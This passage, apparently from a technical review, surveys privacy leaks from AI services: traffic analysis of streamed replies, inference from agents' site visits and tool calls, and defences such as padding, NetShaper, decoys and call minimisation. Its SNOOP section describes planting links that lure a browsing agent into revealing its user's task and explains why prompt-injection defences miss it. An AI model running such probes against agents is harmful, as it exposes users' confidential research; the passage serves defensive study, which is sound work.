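McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless judge that the attack is probably not practical against padded traffic with current techniques. Their main experiment suggests why. The best classifier scored 98.6% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 93.4% on Microsoft's. The gap was much wider when they projected both results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. The eavesdropper could find half of the target conversations on OpenAI's service without a false alarm, but finding even 10% of them on Microsoft's would produce about 42 false alarms for every correct one.

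That reasoning depends on the topic being rare. The trader in the takeover case has 1,000 sessions from one law firm, of which 20 concern takeovers. If a classifier found 10% of the takeover sessions, with the same rate of false alarms as on Microsoft's service, about 83% of the sessions it flagged would concern takeovers. The trader's real task would be harder, since the other sessions would also be legal work. But a defence that protects one person among millions may protect a small, closely watched group much less.

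There are other reasons to treat the judgement with some caution. McDonald and Bar Or do not report the projected precision for padded traffic, and both worked for the company whose padding they assessed.

On a December 2025 podcast featuring McDonald and Bar Or, McDonald advised providers to combine padding with sending tokens in groups of about ten. McDonald expects users not to notice the grouping, because current models write so quickly, and says padding adds very little overhead. The combination is sensible because grouping hides some of the timing information that padding leaves exposed, but the Whisper Leak paper doesn't test it. Both researchers also recalled live demonstrations in which the classifier recognised the topic before the reply had finished, so disguising only an answer's total length would not stop the attack.

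### Sending at a constant rate, or nearly so

Sending fixed-size messages at a constant rate gives the strongest protection of these methods. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) tested this on streamed video. Without this protection, a classifier identified which of 40 videos someone was watching with 99% accuracy. At a constant rate, its accuracy fell to 2.5%, the same as guessing. However, the sender must either always send at its peak rate or make users wait.

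NetShaper tries to keep most of the protection while letting the amount of traffic follow demand. All data passes through an encrypted tunnel with a queue at the entrance, and the system repeats three steps at fixed intervals:

1. It measures how many bytes are waiting in the queue.
2. It adds a random number, positive or negative, to that measurement.
3. It sends exactly that many bytes. If the number is larger than the queue, filler makes up the difference. If it is smaller, the remaining data waits.

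Suppose 400 bytes are waiting and the random number is +300. The tunnel sends 700 bytes, of which 300 are filler. If the number is −150, it sends 250 bytes and holds back the other 150. Since the intervals are fixed, the eavesdropper learns only a series of noisy totals.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn from a result. For any two similar streams $a$ and $b$, and any set of traffic patterns $R$,

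$$P(R \mid a) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \mid b) + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure and $\varepsilon$ measures the privacy loss. Two streams are similar if they differ by at most a chosen number of bytes in any window of, say, five seconds. With $\varepsilon = 1$, and ignoring $\delta$, any traffic pattern is at most 2.7 times as likely under one of two similar streams as under the other. This limit holds for any classifier an observer uses, including future ones.

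A strong guarantee requires a lot of noise. Sabzi and colleagues calculate that hiding differences of up to 2.5 megabytes between videos with $\varepsilon = 1$, over only four intervals, takes noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes per interval. With $\varepsilon = 200$, less than 0.3 megabytes is enough, and the classifiers still fail. But $e^{200}$ has 87 digits, so the formula provides no useful guarantee at that setting. Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the formal guarantee and the test results. The low-noise version of NetShaper is therefore supported by the same kind of evidence as random padding, which is that the classifiers tried so far could not beat it. The guarantee also weakens as a stream gets longer. A setting that gives $\varepsilon = 1$ for five seconds gives 8.9 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour.

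The delay depends mostly on the interval. Over a very fast local link, small responses took about 30 milliseconds with 10-millisecond intervals and 77 milliseconds with 100-millisecond intervals. NetShaper added about a thousandth as much extra traffic as constant-rate sending did, but the comparison favors NetShaper because the constant-rate system always sent enough for 1,000 clients. Sharing a tunnel among many users lowers the overhead for each, since the same noise protects them all.

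Sabzi and colleagues did not test AI traffic, and text would raise a different problem. If two answers differed by at most 10 kilobytes, the same proportions would require noise of about 72 kilobytes per interval. Most connections could carry that easily, but it is far more than the text waiting in the queue. In many intervals, a negative noise value would therefore stop the tunnel from sending anything, and words would reach the user in irregular bursts.

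NetShaper also needs equipment or software at both ends. The law firm and its AI provider could each run a gateway, but a provider could not protect someone in a café unless that person installed a client.

### When hiding one signal is enough

A provider with a limited budget might hope to hide sizes and ignore the rest. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, set out how to check whether that would work. They divide the total leak, measured in bits, into three parts:

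$$I(V;S,D,T) = I(V;S) + I(V;D \mid S) + I(V;T \mid S,D)$$

$V$ is what the eavesdropper wants to know, and $S$, $D$ and $T$ are the sizes, directions and times of the packets. The first part is what the eavesdropper can learn about $V$ from the sizes alone, the second is what the directions add once the sizes are known, and the third is what the times add once both are known.

The equation is a standard result of information theory that always holds exactly, and it shows why a defence can protect less than expected. If long words always arrive late on a service, timing adds nothing for an eavesdropper who can already see message sizes. Padding the messages hides their sizes, but the eavesdropper can then use the delays to find the long words. Padding is enough only if directions and timing add nothing once it is in place, and a provider can test for this on its own traffic.

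Liu and colleagues ran such a test on visits to 95 websites through Tor, a network that hides its users' browsing by relaying it in cells of equal size. FRONT, a defence that adds dummy packets, increased the number of packets by 41% and cut the information in the balance of incoming and outgoing packets from 0.637 to 0.236 bits. The extra information from timing hardly changed, going from 0.018 to 0.021 bits.

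Liu and colleagues conclude that timing still leaks, because the margin of error for their estimate of 0.021 bits excludes zero. This is weak evidence, since their estimation method tends to give a small positive figure even when the true amount is zero. The drop in the packet balance is much clearer. They also say that they have not proved that every defence of a single signal must fail. Their theory doesn't yet cover defences that queue data, as NetShaper does. They could not study sizes, which matter most in AI traffic, because Tor's cells are all the same size.

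Pouryousef and colleagues similarly conclude that a defence for AI services has to reshape the whole traffic pattern, because their classifiers combine sizes, timing and bursts. They also suggest that applications reword prompts, which weakened their attack without stopping it.

### Which providers have acted

Cloudflare began padding its streams in 2024, in response to the attack by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI adds a field called "obfuscation" to each streamed message and fills it with random text of varying length. Microsoft says that its Azure service later copied this, and that Mistral uses a field called "p" to similar effect.

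Other providers declined to make changes or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or do not name them, but the 28 models they tested came from 11 companies, and they report no fix at the other seven: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. A summary by the news aggregator Particle News, *Microsoft details Whisper Leak that reveals AI chat topics*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google as having no fix in late 2025. McDonald and Bar Or tested the APIs that developers use, so it is unclear whether these companies' own chatbots were protected.

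These accounts describe the situation in late 2025, and a provider can change its streaming format at any time. A developer can check a service's current behaviour by looking for a field of random text in the raw messages of a streamed answer. The developer may also want to check what their own application sends to its users, because it may strip out the provider's padding.

Padding does not protect conversations that took place before the provider added it. Bar Or points out that an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and analyse it later. If the provider has added padding by then, the eavesdropper would need training recordings from before the change.

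### What users can do for themselves

Turning off streaming is the most effective simple precaution. An eavesdropper then sees little more than the response's total size and how long it took, though these still show roughly how much the model wrote. Bar Or recommends this when nobody is waiting to read the text, such as when a program labels a collection of files. Chatbot users would find it more annoying, and many chatbots may not offer the choice.

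Microsoft also suggests a VPN, which hides the destination from the café's Wi-Fi or the firm's internet provider and mixes AI traffic with everything else in the tunnel. A VPN does not reliably hide sizes and timing. Classifiers trained by Alhazbi and colleagues still identified models through one, though less accurately. The VPN company can see the user's address and the destination, and anyone watching the connection between the VPN and the AI provider can see the stream of packets. A relay that forwards requests from many people has the same weakness. If it decrypts the requests to forward them, its operator can also read them.

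McDonald warns that token lengths could greatly reduce the number of guesses needed to find a password, especially one made of ordinary words. Programmers often leave passwords in code they send to an AI assistant. The upload normally goes in one piece, so the password is at risk mainly when the assistant repeats it in a streamed reply.

Running the model locally keeps the conversation off the network, but other software on the same computer may still be able to recover it. A model produces numbers that stand for tokens, and the program running it looks each one up in a table to turn it into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes how an attacker's program on the same machine can reconstruct the answer by observing which parts of the processor's cache these lookups use. Shuffling the table or restarting the model forces the attacker to learn the pattern again, which makes the attack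 harder but doesn't prevent it. The user can also stop programs from sharing a processor core, but this significantly reduces speed.

For most people, an attacker with software already on their computer is a less likely threat than someone watching the network, so a local model better protects plain conversation. It helps much less with an agent, which still has to fetch web pages and call outside tools.

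## What do an agent's visits to websites give away?

The web pages an agent fetches depend on the question it is researching, so its visits can reveal that question even when the agent and its model run on the user's own computer. Suppose that within ten minutes the associate's laptop contacts a database of company filings, a competition authority, a shipping trade paper and the website of Norvane Marine. The firm's internet provider can't read the pages, but it can see the names of the sites. Those names come close to revealing the client's plan, and they identify the target, which a topic classifier wouldn't do.

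When a firm moves its agent from the cloud to its own computers for confidentiality, the agent's operator no longer receives the firm's prompts, but the firm's internet provider can now see which websites the agent visits.

### Reconstructing the question from the list of sites

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested how much an observer could learn from such a list, which they say could expose a company's interest in mergers and acquisitions, for example. Their observer sees the name of each site, the time of each visit and the amount of data, but not the individual pages or their contents. They list several parties in this position, including domain-name resolvers, internet providers, VPN companies and corporate or government firewalls. They assume the user has no VPN and the site names are unencrypted.

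The attack has three steps:

1. The observer collects questions like those that real users ask, and runs a research agent on each one.
2. The observer records which sites the agent visits, leaving out advertising and tracking services and any packet under 7 kilobytes.
3. The observer gives a language model five of these site lists with their questions, adds the victim's site list, and asks for the question behind it.

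In one of the five examples, the agent had visited the websites of UNICEF, a US library of medical research and a Hong Kong children's charity. The question was about how infants in East Asia typically develop in their first year.

Jeong and colleagues kept 20 questions for testing from each of three collections built for TREC, a US government programme that evaluates search engines. In the main experiment, the open-source agent GPT Researcher visited about 70 sites per question, and GPT-4o reconstructed the questions.

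A reconstructed question can reveal what the user wanted even when its wording is quite different from the original. The researchers therefore designed OBELS (Ontology-aware Behavioral Leakage Score), which uses a language model to compare the two. The model first reduces both questions to triplets of purpose, type of source and subject. "Compare Italy and Spain's digital nomad visas" might become (compare, visa process, Italy and Spain). The model then scores the match from 0 to 1 on four points: the purpose, the type of source, the meaning of the subject, and how specific the subject is.

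The reconstructions scored 0.77 for purpose, 0.74 for type of source, 0.52 for meaning and 0.64 for specificity. The abstract describes this as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the prompts, but the figures are average similarity scores, not percentages of knowledge recovered. The scoring model was also told to be generous with partial matches. A separate model judged whether the reconstructed question would lead an agent to do essentially the same task, and the average score was only 0.42. On that scale, 0.5 means the same general topic with some important drift, and 0.4 means only a loose connection. An observer could usually tell what kind of research was under way but would often get the details wrong.

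Running the agent on open models instead of OpenAI's made little difference, with scores of 0.74 for purpose and 0.75 for type of source. The choice of agent mattered more. Scores on the same measures fell to between 0.54 and 0.63 for two general web agents, AutoGen and Browser-Use. AutoGen's recordings were the most realistic because they included the advertising and tracking connections that a real observer would see, whereas GPT Researcher's came from its own log of the pages it read. The headline scores may therefore be too high for real traffic, although AutoGen and Browser-Use also searched less widely, which could explain some of the gap.

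Site names helped the observer more than timing, which gave no consistent improvement. Seeing full page addresses raised the observer's score on the same-task measure to 0.60. Hiding some of the sites had little effect until very few remained visible.

| Share of sites visible | Purpose | Type of source | Meaning | Same task | Usefulness of the agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 8.55 |
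| 40% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 8.50 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 8.60 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 8.54 |
| 2% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 7.65 |

With 2% of the sites, the observer has only one or two names but still scores 0.41 for type of source. Vague guesses evidently earn a fair amount of credit on this measure, so 0.74 is less impressive than it looks. The last column is a language model's rating of the agent's reports. The rating hardly changed until 90% of the sites were gone, so most of the visits exposed the user without improving the answer.

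### Inferring personal traits from a week of browsing

An observer who can link several sessions to one person can also try to infer that person's traits. Jeong and colleagues took 50 fictional people from a public collection that describes each by 32 traits, such as age, religion, occupation and political views. They picked five traits per person and had GPT-4o write three to five questions for each of seven sessions, to simulate a week of use. AutoGen researched the questions, and another model inferred the traits from the sites AutoGen visited. They tested this on 35 of the 50 people.

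After three sessions, the attack typically inferred 6 to 10 traits with a similarity above 0.7. After seven sessions, it usually inferred 12 to 14, and the most it inferred for any person was 19. Health insurance scored highest at 0.98, followed by veteran status at 0.90 and employment status at 0.88. Religion, race and marital status scored between 0.73 and 0.77.

An observer could get some of these scores with little evidence from browsing. Most American adults have health insurance and are not veterans, so someone who always guessed the common answer would do well on both traits. GPT-4o was also told to work the five chosen traits into the questions. Those traits usually scored above 0.7, while the others often scored only a little over 0.5.

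A later test suggests that the method does much worse on conversations written for another purpose. When Liang and colleagues applied it to iKAT, a public collection of personalised conversations, it identified groups of traits with an F1 score of 0.08. It was far better at finding the general subject of single questions from the Stack Exchange websites, with an F1 score of 0.73. The subject of the associate's research matters much more to the trader than the associate's religion.

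### Hiding the question among decoys

Jeong and colleagues tested a defence in which the agent researches decoy questions alongside the real one and shows the user only the real answer. The idea comes from TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides people's web searches among fake ones. A language model writes the decoys, which are on related subjects but have a different purpose. If the user asks how to help a friend with depression, for example, a decoy might compare yoga and meditation for better sleep.

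One decoy lowered the purpose score from 0.77 to 0.61 and the same-task score from 0.42 to 0.19. Five decoys lowered them to 0.57 and 0.18, so most of the reduction came from the first. Shuffling the real and decoy visits together gave less protection, although the researchers had expected more. Decoys written for a person with conflicting traits reduced the accuracy of inferences about occupational traits by 24%, but had little effect on those about personality and none on those about lifestyle.

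With five decoys, an agent runs six research tasks instead of one and makes roughly 420 site visits instead of 70. The decoys may also protect less than these scores indicate, because the attack produced a single guess without separating the six questions. A trader who knew about the decoys could try to recover all six. If one was about buying Norvane Marine, the trader would have a lead worth checking, and the company would stand out if it reappeared the next day among five new decoys.

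An agent can also give away less, with less overhead, by visiting revealing sites less often. It can often use Wikipedia, large forums or the model's own knowledge instead, and the usefulness ratings suggest that it would lose little. But general sources can't replace a company's latest filings. The researchers conclude that strong protection requires hiding the connections with a VPN or an anonymity network.

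### What remains when the names of the sites are hidden

A VPN leaves the size and timing of packets visible. In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) studied whether these reveal the style of browsing. They wrote profiles for 15 kinds of user, including a price-sensitive shopper, a sceptical fact-checker and a cautious older person. A language model used a screenshot of each page to choose what such a user would do next, and a second agent carried out that choice by clicking, typing and scrolling. They ran each profile on ten websites, including Amazon, YouTube and LinkedIn, and added a sixteenth class for other styles.

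The researchers cut the traffic into about 800,000 windows of 1,000 packets and trained a neural network on packet sizes, directions and gaps. Across all ten sites, the network identified which of 15 browsing styles was in use about 84% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. The paper also gives about 80% for what seems to be the same test. Accuracy fell to 55% with a tenth of the training data. When the browsing style was not one of the 15, the network still assigned 34% of windows to one of them.

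Song and colleagues present this as a way to learn who is browsing, but they generated the traffic with AI agents and report no results for human users. They also used only one profile per style, so the network may have learned the habits produced by one set of instructions rather than the habits of cautious older people in general. The experiment is better evidence about agents. It suggests that an agent's standing instructions can shape its browsing enough for an observer to recognise those instructions through a VPN.

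### What ordinary websites see

Unlike an internet provider, a website's operator can see what an agent types and clicks there. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unnecessary personal information agents disclose to shopping sites that only keep logs. Each of its 180 tasks mixed facts the agent needed with facts it did not. In one, the user wanted glucose test strips, so the agent needed to know about the user's diabetes but not about a recent divorce. The agent could disclose the divorce by typing it into the search box or clicking on products labelled for divorced people.

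On Amazon, a Browser-Use agent running GPT-4o directly disclosed unnecessary facts 905 times through clicks and other actions, and 182 times through typed text. A filter that checked only the text would have missed most of these disclosures. On eBay, however, the same agent disclosed more through text (58 times) than through actions (28 times). The researchers knew in advance which facts were unnecessary, so the counts don't measure how easily a website could pick them out.

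In a small test with 13 users, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosure from 59% to 86%. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked better and raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. The law firm could remove the client's name this way, but not the target's, which the agent needs for the research.

### Offering an agent a choice of links

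A website can learn more by choosing which links to offer. In the SNOOP attack, which Liang and colleagues designed, a website presents an agent with references on different subjects and records which one it opens. The attacker does not need to watch the network, but must first place a link on a page that the agent reads. The attack then works as follows:

1. The planted link, with wording such as "For additional references, see ...", leads the agent to the attacker's website.
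2. A page there offers several references on clearly different subjects, each with its own address.
3. The agent opens the reference that best fits its task, and the attacker's server records the choice.
4. The next page offers narrower subjects within the chosen one. If the agent chooses nothing, the website repeats the offer, then returns to a broader subject, then tries another part of the task.
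5. A language model turns the sequence of choices into a likely question. It can also combine several questions into a profile of the user.

Suppose the associate's agent follows such a link from an article on merger rules. The first page has links on company law, tax, employment and property, and the agent opens company law. The second has links on insolvency, takeovers, directors' duties and share issues, and it opens takeovers. A third page could list four industries, and the next could list companies in the industry the agent chose.

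Liang and colleagues compared this with five other ways an agent's behaviour could reveal one of four subjects. The last column is the product of the previous two and shows how often each method worked across all trials.

| Signal | How it identifies the subject | Signal appeared | Correct when it appeared | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which of four links the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% | 93% |
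| Binary | Whether it opens an optional link, in two rounds | 95.8% | 89.6% | 86% |
| Count | How many times it asks for the next item | 90.2% | 73.5% | 66% |
| Sequence | The order in which it opens three resources | 94.1% | 67.9% | 64% |
| Timing | How long it waits before continuing | 87.3% | 58.6% | 51% |
| Size | How much of a file it requests | 41.5% | 62.4% | 26% |

The choice of link was the best signal because the agent would open the most relevant link anyway. The other signals depend on details unrelated to the subject. For instance, network delays affect timing, and many agents download a whole file when they need only part of it.

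### How much can a few clicks reveal?

A choice among $k$ equally likely links carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a choice among four carries 2. SNOOP used an average of 6.5 probes per question on the Stack Exchange set. Liang and colleagues do not state how many links each probe offered, but with four the total would be at most

$$6.5 \times \log_2 4 = 13 \text{ bits}$$

That is enough to distinguish $2^{13}$, or 8,192, possibilities. Mistakes by the agent reduce that number. If its choice is right 93.8% of the time and the errors fall evenly on the other three links, each choice carries about 1.57 bits, and 6.5 choices carry about 10.2 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 1,200 possibilities.

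Either figure is far too small to specify a question's wording. It can still narrow the subject a great deal, because the attacker writes each new page based on the previous choice and leaves out subjects already ruled out. The language model then fills in the wording.

Narrow subjects are harder to tell apart than broad ones. In a controlled test, the attack got all four levels right 49% of the time, compared with the roughly 77% expected if every level were as reliable as the first. When a single page offered all the detailed options, the attack was right 14% of the time.

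In the full test, Liang and colleagues ran four agents with three language models each on 500 Stack Exchange questions and 378 turns of conversation from iKAT. They counted how many of the main concepts in each question SNOOP recovered, with half credit for a closely related broader or narrower concept. The average F1 score was 0.89 for the Stack Exchange questions and 0.80 for the profiles of iKAT users. Financial questions, like the law firm's, were among the easiest, at 0.93.

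When the researchers replaced each of one agent's choices with a random one, F1 for the Stack Exchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10, which supports the claim that the choices themselves carried the information.

The score of 0.89 leaves out the 6% of attempts in which SNOOP recorded no usable choices. Counting those as failures would lower the score to about 0.84. A bigger limitation is that the researchers ran the agents beforehand to find out which pages they visited early in each task, then added the link to 2,600 of those pages. A real attacker would have to predict the pages and be able to edit them. The trader might post a link on a forum or a small legal blog, but probably couldn't add one to a regulator's website.

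The user might not notice the detour. During the attack, the agent's answers still covered 87% of the concepts in the reference answers, compared with 93% without it, and were about 1.3 times as long.

### Why existing defences barely affected SNOOP

Liang and colleagues tried four defences designed for agents that read untrusted web pages. None reduced the F1 scores by more than 0.03.

| Defence | What it does | Why SNOOP gets past it |
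|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks web text as data so that the agent does not obey it as instructions | The agent chooses a relevant link without obeying anything |
| Firewalls | Removes suspicious text from web pages and private details from requests | The request contains only the address of a reference |
| Task Shield | Blocks actions that do not serve the user's task | Opening a relevant reference does serve the task |
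| Fides | Tracks confidential information and stops it from leaving | No confidential text leaves |

These defences check what an agent sends or whether its action is legitimate. A request for the second of four references passes both checks because no sensitive text leaves the computer. The attacker can learn the subject only by knowing what the other three references were. A stricter version of Fides could treat the agent's choice as confidential, since it depends on the user's question, but that rule would block nearly every useful click on the web.

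The defences reduced how often SNOOP got any usable choices by up to seven percentage points. Stopping the agent from following the planted link would end the attack, but the link looks like an ordinary reference.

### Fetching everything and choosing in private

Liang and colleagues propose a defence called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, which keeps the agent's choice of pages on the user's side. When the agent reaches a page, the system downloads everything the page links to, up to a fixed limit, whatever the user asked. The agent then picks what it needs from the local copies. If it needs a page that was not downloaded, the system fetches that page along with randomly chosen ones, in random order.

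In the takeover example, the attacker's server would record requests for pages on company law, tax, employment and property, and the attacker could not tell which one the agent read. The F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Stack Exchange questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 for the profiles.

The attacker still recovers nearly all the right concepts, but they are now mixed with many wrong ones. On the Stack Exchange questions, recall fell only from 0.92 to 0.91, while precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29. For a question with five main concepts, the attacker would get a list of about 16. That is a weak basis for a profile, but it may be enough for someone looking for one particular thing. The trader could check the list for "takeover" and follow up with other evidence, though the word would often be there by chance.

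The main drawback is extra traffic. The average number of pages fetched per Stack Exchange question rose from 6.5 to 27.9. The language model ran for 285 seconds instead of 224 and processed about 30% more tokens. Websites would also have to serve more than four times as many pages to each agent.

The researchers tested the defence only against SNOOP. The defence hides which link the agent wanted on a page, but the agent still visited that page because of the question. The extra downloads would add some unrelated sites to the list that an internet provider sees, much as decoys do, but if the associate's agent goes straight to Norvane Marine's website, that name is still on the list.

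## What can tool providers infer from the calls an agent makes?

A tool provider can read the arguments of every call it receives, and these include some of the conversation's content. It therefore needs little inference from behaviour to learn what an agent is looking for, but it may still have to infer why the user wants the information and what kind of person the user is.

### What one provider sees and what a gateway sees

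Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the full conversation stays with the application that runs the agent. Each server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what observers can still see as a trace, an ordered list of calls that records each call's server, tool name and description, arguments and result. A local observer, such as a company with one MCP server, sees only the calls to that server. A global observer, such as a gateway, sees the whole trace and can join traces from several tasks if it knows they came from the same user.

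Companies that make agents can be global observers too. Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, a help page for developers, states that the company's telemetry includes all the data passed into tool calls and the servers' responses. Even without telemetry, a company that hosts the model handles most of this data, because the model writes the calls and reads the results.

Tool providers can often link separate calls. According to OpenAI's *Reference* for developers, ChatGPT can attach a rough location to a tool call, along with anonymised identifiers for the user, the conversation and the organisation. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* dates the conversation identifier to January 2026. The user identifier helps providers limit how often each person calls a tool. None of the identifiers is a name, but a provider could use the organisation's identifier to group all the requests from one law firm. A single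 request that mentioned the firm would then reveal where the whole group came from.

### Working out the request

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentMiner*, tested how well a semi-honest MCP provider could reconstruct a user's request from the calls. In one of their examples, a user with high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes asks for heart-healthy foods and a week-long diet plan. The agent calls two tools, Heart_Healthy_Food_Recommender and Heart_Healthy_Diet_Planner. For each call, the attack has a language model analyse three things in turn:

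1. **The tool's purpose.** The name and description of the first tool suggest that someone wants food that is good for the heart.
2. **The arguments.** The first call lists all three conditions and a preference for fish and vegetables. The second repeats the conditions and adds an age of 45, a weight, a height and a light level of physical activity.
3. **The result.** The model checks whether the result fits its guess and uses it to fill gaps. A list of low-salt recipes, for instance, would support the idea that the user wants to lower their blood pressure through diet.

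The model then combines its conclusions from the separate calls. Here it concluded that the user wanted to manage the three conditions through diet.

That conclusion is correct, but nearly all of it was already in the arguments, along with the user's age and weight, which the conclusion left out. The gap is clearer in a legal example, where an agent sent a negotiation tool the client's priorities in order, starting with a non-disclosure agreement. The attack revealed only that someone was planning a negotiation over software licences and had client priorities to consider, so the other side in that negotiation would learn far more by reading the log.

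Yao and colleagues tested the attack on ToolACE, a synthetic collection of 11,300 dialogues, 1,043 of which involve tool calls. They tried six language models as the attacker, and three other models judged whether each inferred intent matched the original request. The match rate ranged from 73% with Qwen3 to 86% with Gemini 2.5. The abstract's "over 85%" is the best of the six results, although four of them were above 83%.

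Removing any one of the three kinds of information lowered the share of matches by 14% to 22%. Without the arguments, the attack also recovered 18% to 20% fewer of the names and places in the request. For example, when a user asked which languages people speak in Brazil, this version could reconstruct only a question about whether Portuguese was common in some country.

The 86% success rate may not hold for a real provider. The judges were language models that gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether two sentences had the same intent, so they may have accepted loose matches. They agreed with one another to within four percentage points, but they may all be lenient in the same way. Many requests in such a collection also correspond closely to a single tool, such as a request for a list of upcoming Azure events. Few requests were sensitive. Only 204 of the dialogues contain the word "health", and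 some of those are about the environment.

The set-up also sends every call for a request to one server. A company that hosts only one of the tools would see less, so the results apply best to a gateway or to a provider whose own tools can handle the whole request.

### Building a profile of the user

Duan and colleagues asked whether tool calls reveal lasting facts about a person. Their benchmark, PrivacyTrace, contains 1,000 synthetic people whose characteristics follow population statistics for 26 countries. Each has 17 attributes, including age, religion, occupation and health conditions, as well as a name, email address, phone number and government identity number.

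A language model wrote four tasks for each person, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. A model also played the user, and an agent carried out the tasks with real tools from 25 servers. The 4,000 runs produced 67,950 calls, or about 17 per run. The attacker, also a language model, then guessed all 17 attributes from the calls. The table gives the share it guessed correctly.

| What the attacker had | Correct guesses |
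|---|---|
| No calls, only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| Tool names, descriptions and order of calls in one task | 14.53% |
| The same, with results | 24.54% |
| The same, with arguments | 27.71% |
| Everything from one task | 26.25% |
| Everything one server received in a task | 24.24% |
| Everything from four linked tasks | 32.77% |

The attacker did worse with tool names and the order of calls than with no calls at all. Adding the arguments raised that score by 13.18 percentage points, while adding the returned results instead raised it by 10.01. Adding both scored slightly lower than adding arguments alone, perhaps because a list of hotels or products contains many options that don't describe the user. The leak in this test therefore came from the content, not from the pattern of the calls. A classifier trained on many traces might infer more from that pattern, since AgentPrint's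 tests suggest that even a person's choice of agents reveals something about their occupation.

The attacker recovered only 35 of 16,000 identifiers: 34 names and one phone number. This is weak evidence that real users' identifiers are safe, because the model that wrote the tasks had instructions to leave identifiers out. A real user who asks an agent to book a flight, for example, has to supply a name.

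The identifiers also lower the averages. When they are excluded, the attacker was right about 34% of the time using one task, compared with roughly 23% for guessing. It did best on citizenship, at 58%, and religion, at 50%. Some of that success would be possible without any calls. China accounts for about 27% of the population the profiles represent, so always answering "Chinese" would be right about citizenship roughly a quarter of the time. The guessing model did not have these population figures, so its 17.97% accuracy is probably a low baseline. But an attacker with the calls could use the same figures, so it is unclear how the gap would change.

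Health tasks revealed less than shopping tasks (23% compared with 32%). Maps, flight searches and weather services were among the most revealing tools because their calls contain places and dates.

The profiles would be cheap but unreliable. The default attacker cost about one cent per task. In a separate test, it first selected the attributes that the calls seemed to support, about three per task, and inferred 46% of them correctly. A company that used such profiles to set prices or choose advertisements might tolerate that error rate, but someone investigating a particular person would need other evidence.

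### Why one attack succeeds more often than the other

The gap between 86% and 26% exists mostly because a call reveals more about the user's request than about the user. An agent can't ask for Norvane Marine's bond terms without naming the company, so an observer can almost read the associate's current task from the call. The same call contains almost nothing about the associate's age, religion or marital status, so an attacker has to guess these from faint clues. The scoring also differs, because Yao and colleagues accepted a sentence with the right general intent, while Duan and colleagues required the correct value for each attribute.

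A low profiling score therefore doesn't mean the law firm is safe, because the trader wants to know about the deal. The distinction matters less in medicine, where a single call can reveal a lasting fact, such as the prediabetes of the user who asked for a diet plan.

### Sending less to each tool

Agents often send tools more information than the tools need. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents business tasks that involved several tools, such as recording a patient's symptoms and then taking a payment. The agents scored between 92% and 98% on task completion, but they disclosed about 51% of the private facts they should have kept out of support tickets and about 35% of those they should have kept out of handoffs to other teams. Tickets and handoffs usually have free-text fields, where an agent can easily add background that nobody asked for.

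Agents often send tool providers private information that the task doesn't require, and telling them not to helps only somewhat. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models on 20 everyday tasks and found that between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained unnecessary private information. Explicit privacy instructions lowered this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3.

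Li and Xu therefore built a program that rewrites each call before it leaves. It deletes optional details, makes others vaguer, shortens precise values such as coordinates, or substitutes dummy values. To measure the effect, they give each call a privacy cost:

$$PC = \sum_j S_j \cdot E \cdot N_j$$

$S_j$ is the sensitivity of item $j$, from 1 to 4. $E$ is higher the less the user can trust the provider, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. $N_j$ is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. Suppose a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends an outside weather service the cancer hospital's name, street address and postcode. The total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. ToolMinimize replaces all three items with "New York, NY", which lowers the total to 0 and still returns the right forecast.

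On 307 calls written by three models that were current at the time, the program lowered the total on Li and Xu's own privacy measure by 81% to 92%. It also reduced the number of private items that appeared in more than one call of the same task from 17 to 5, which would make calls harder to link. But both results count only what the program detects, and its default version found fewer than half of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. Li and Xu didn't run an attack like IntentMiner on the rewritten calls, so it is unclear how much less a provider could infer from them.

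This defence can't withhold information that a tool needs to do its job. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks, four failed, all because the program had removed an address that a maps service needed. Likewise, a filings database can't return Norvane Marine's accounts unless the agent names the company. The agent could instead request the accounts of every listed shipping company and pick out the right ones on the firm's own computers, if the database allows bulk downloads and the firm is willing to pay for them.

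### Splitting, unlinking and adding decoys

Dividing a task among several providers gives each of them less to work with. Duan and colleagues didn't test this as a defence, but they did compare observers who saw only one server's calls with observers who saw the whole task. Guessing was right 18.0% of the time, observers who saw one server's calls were right 24.2% of the time, and those who saw the whole task were right 27.3% of the time. Seeing one server's calls therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that seeing the whole task did. Splitting would protect the takeover even less, because the target's name would appear in calls to most of the providers. A gateway that relays all the calls would also still see the whole task.

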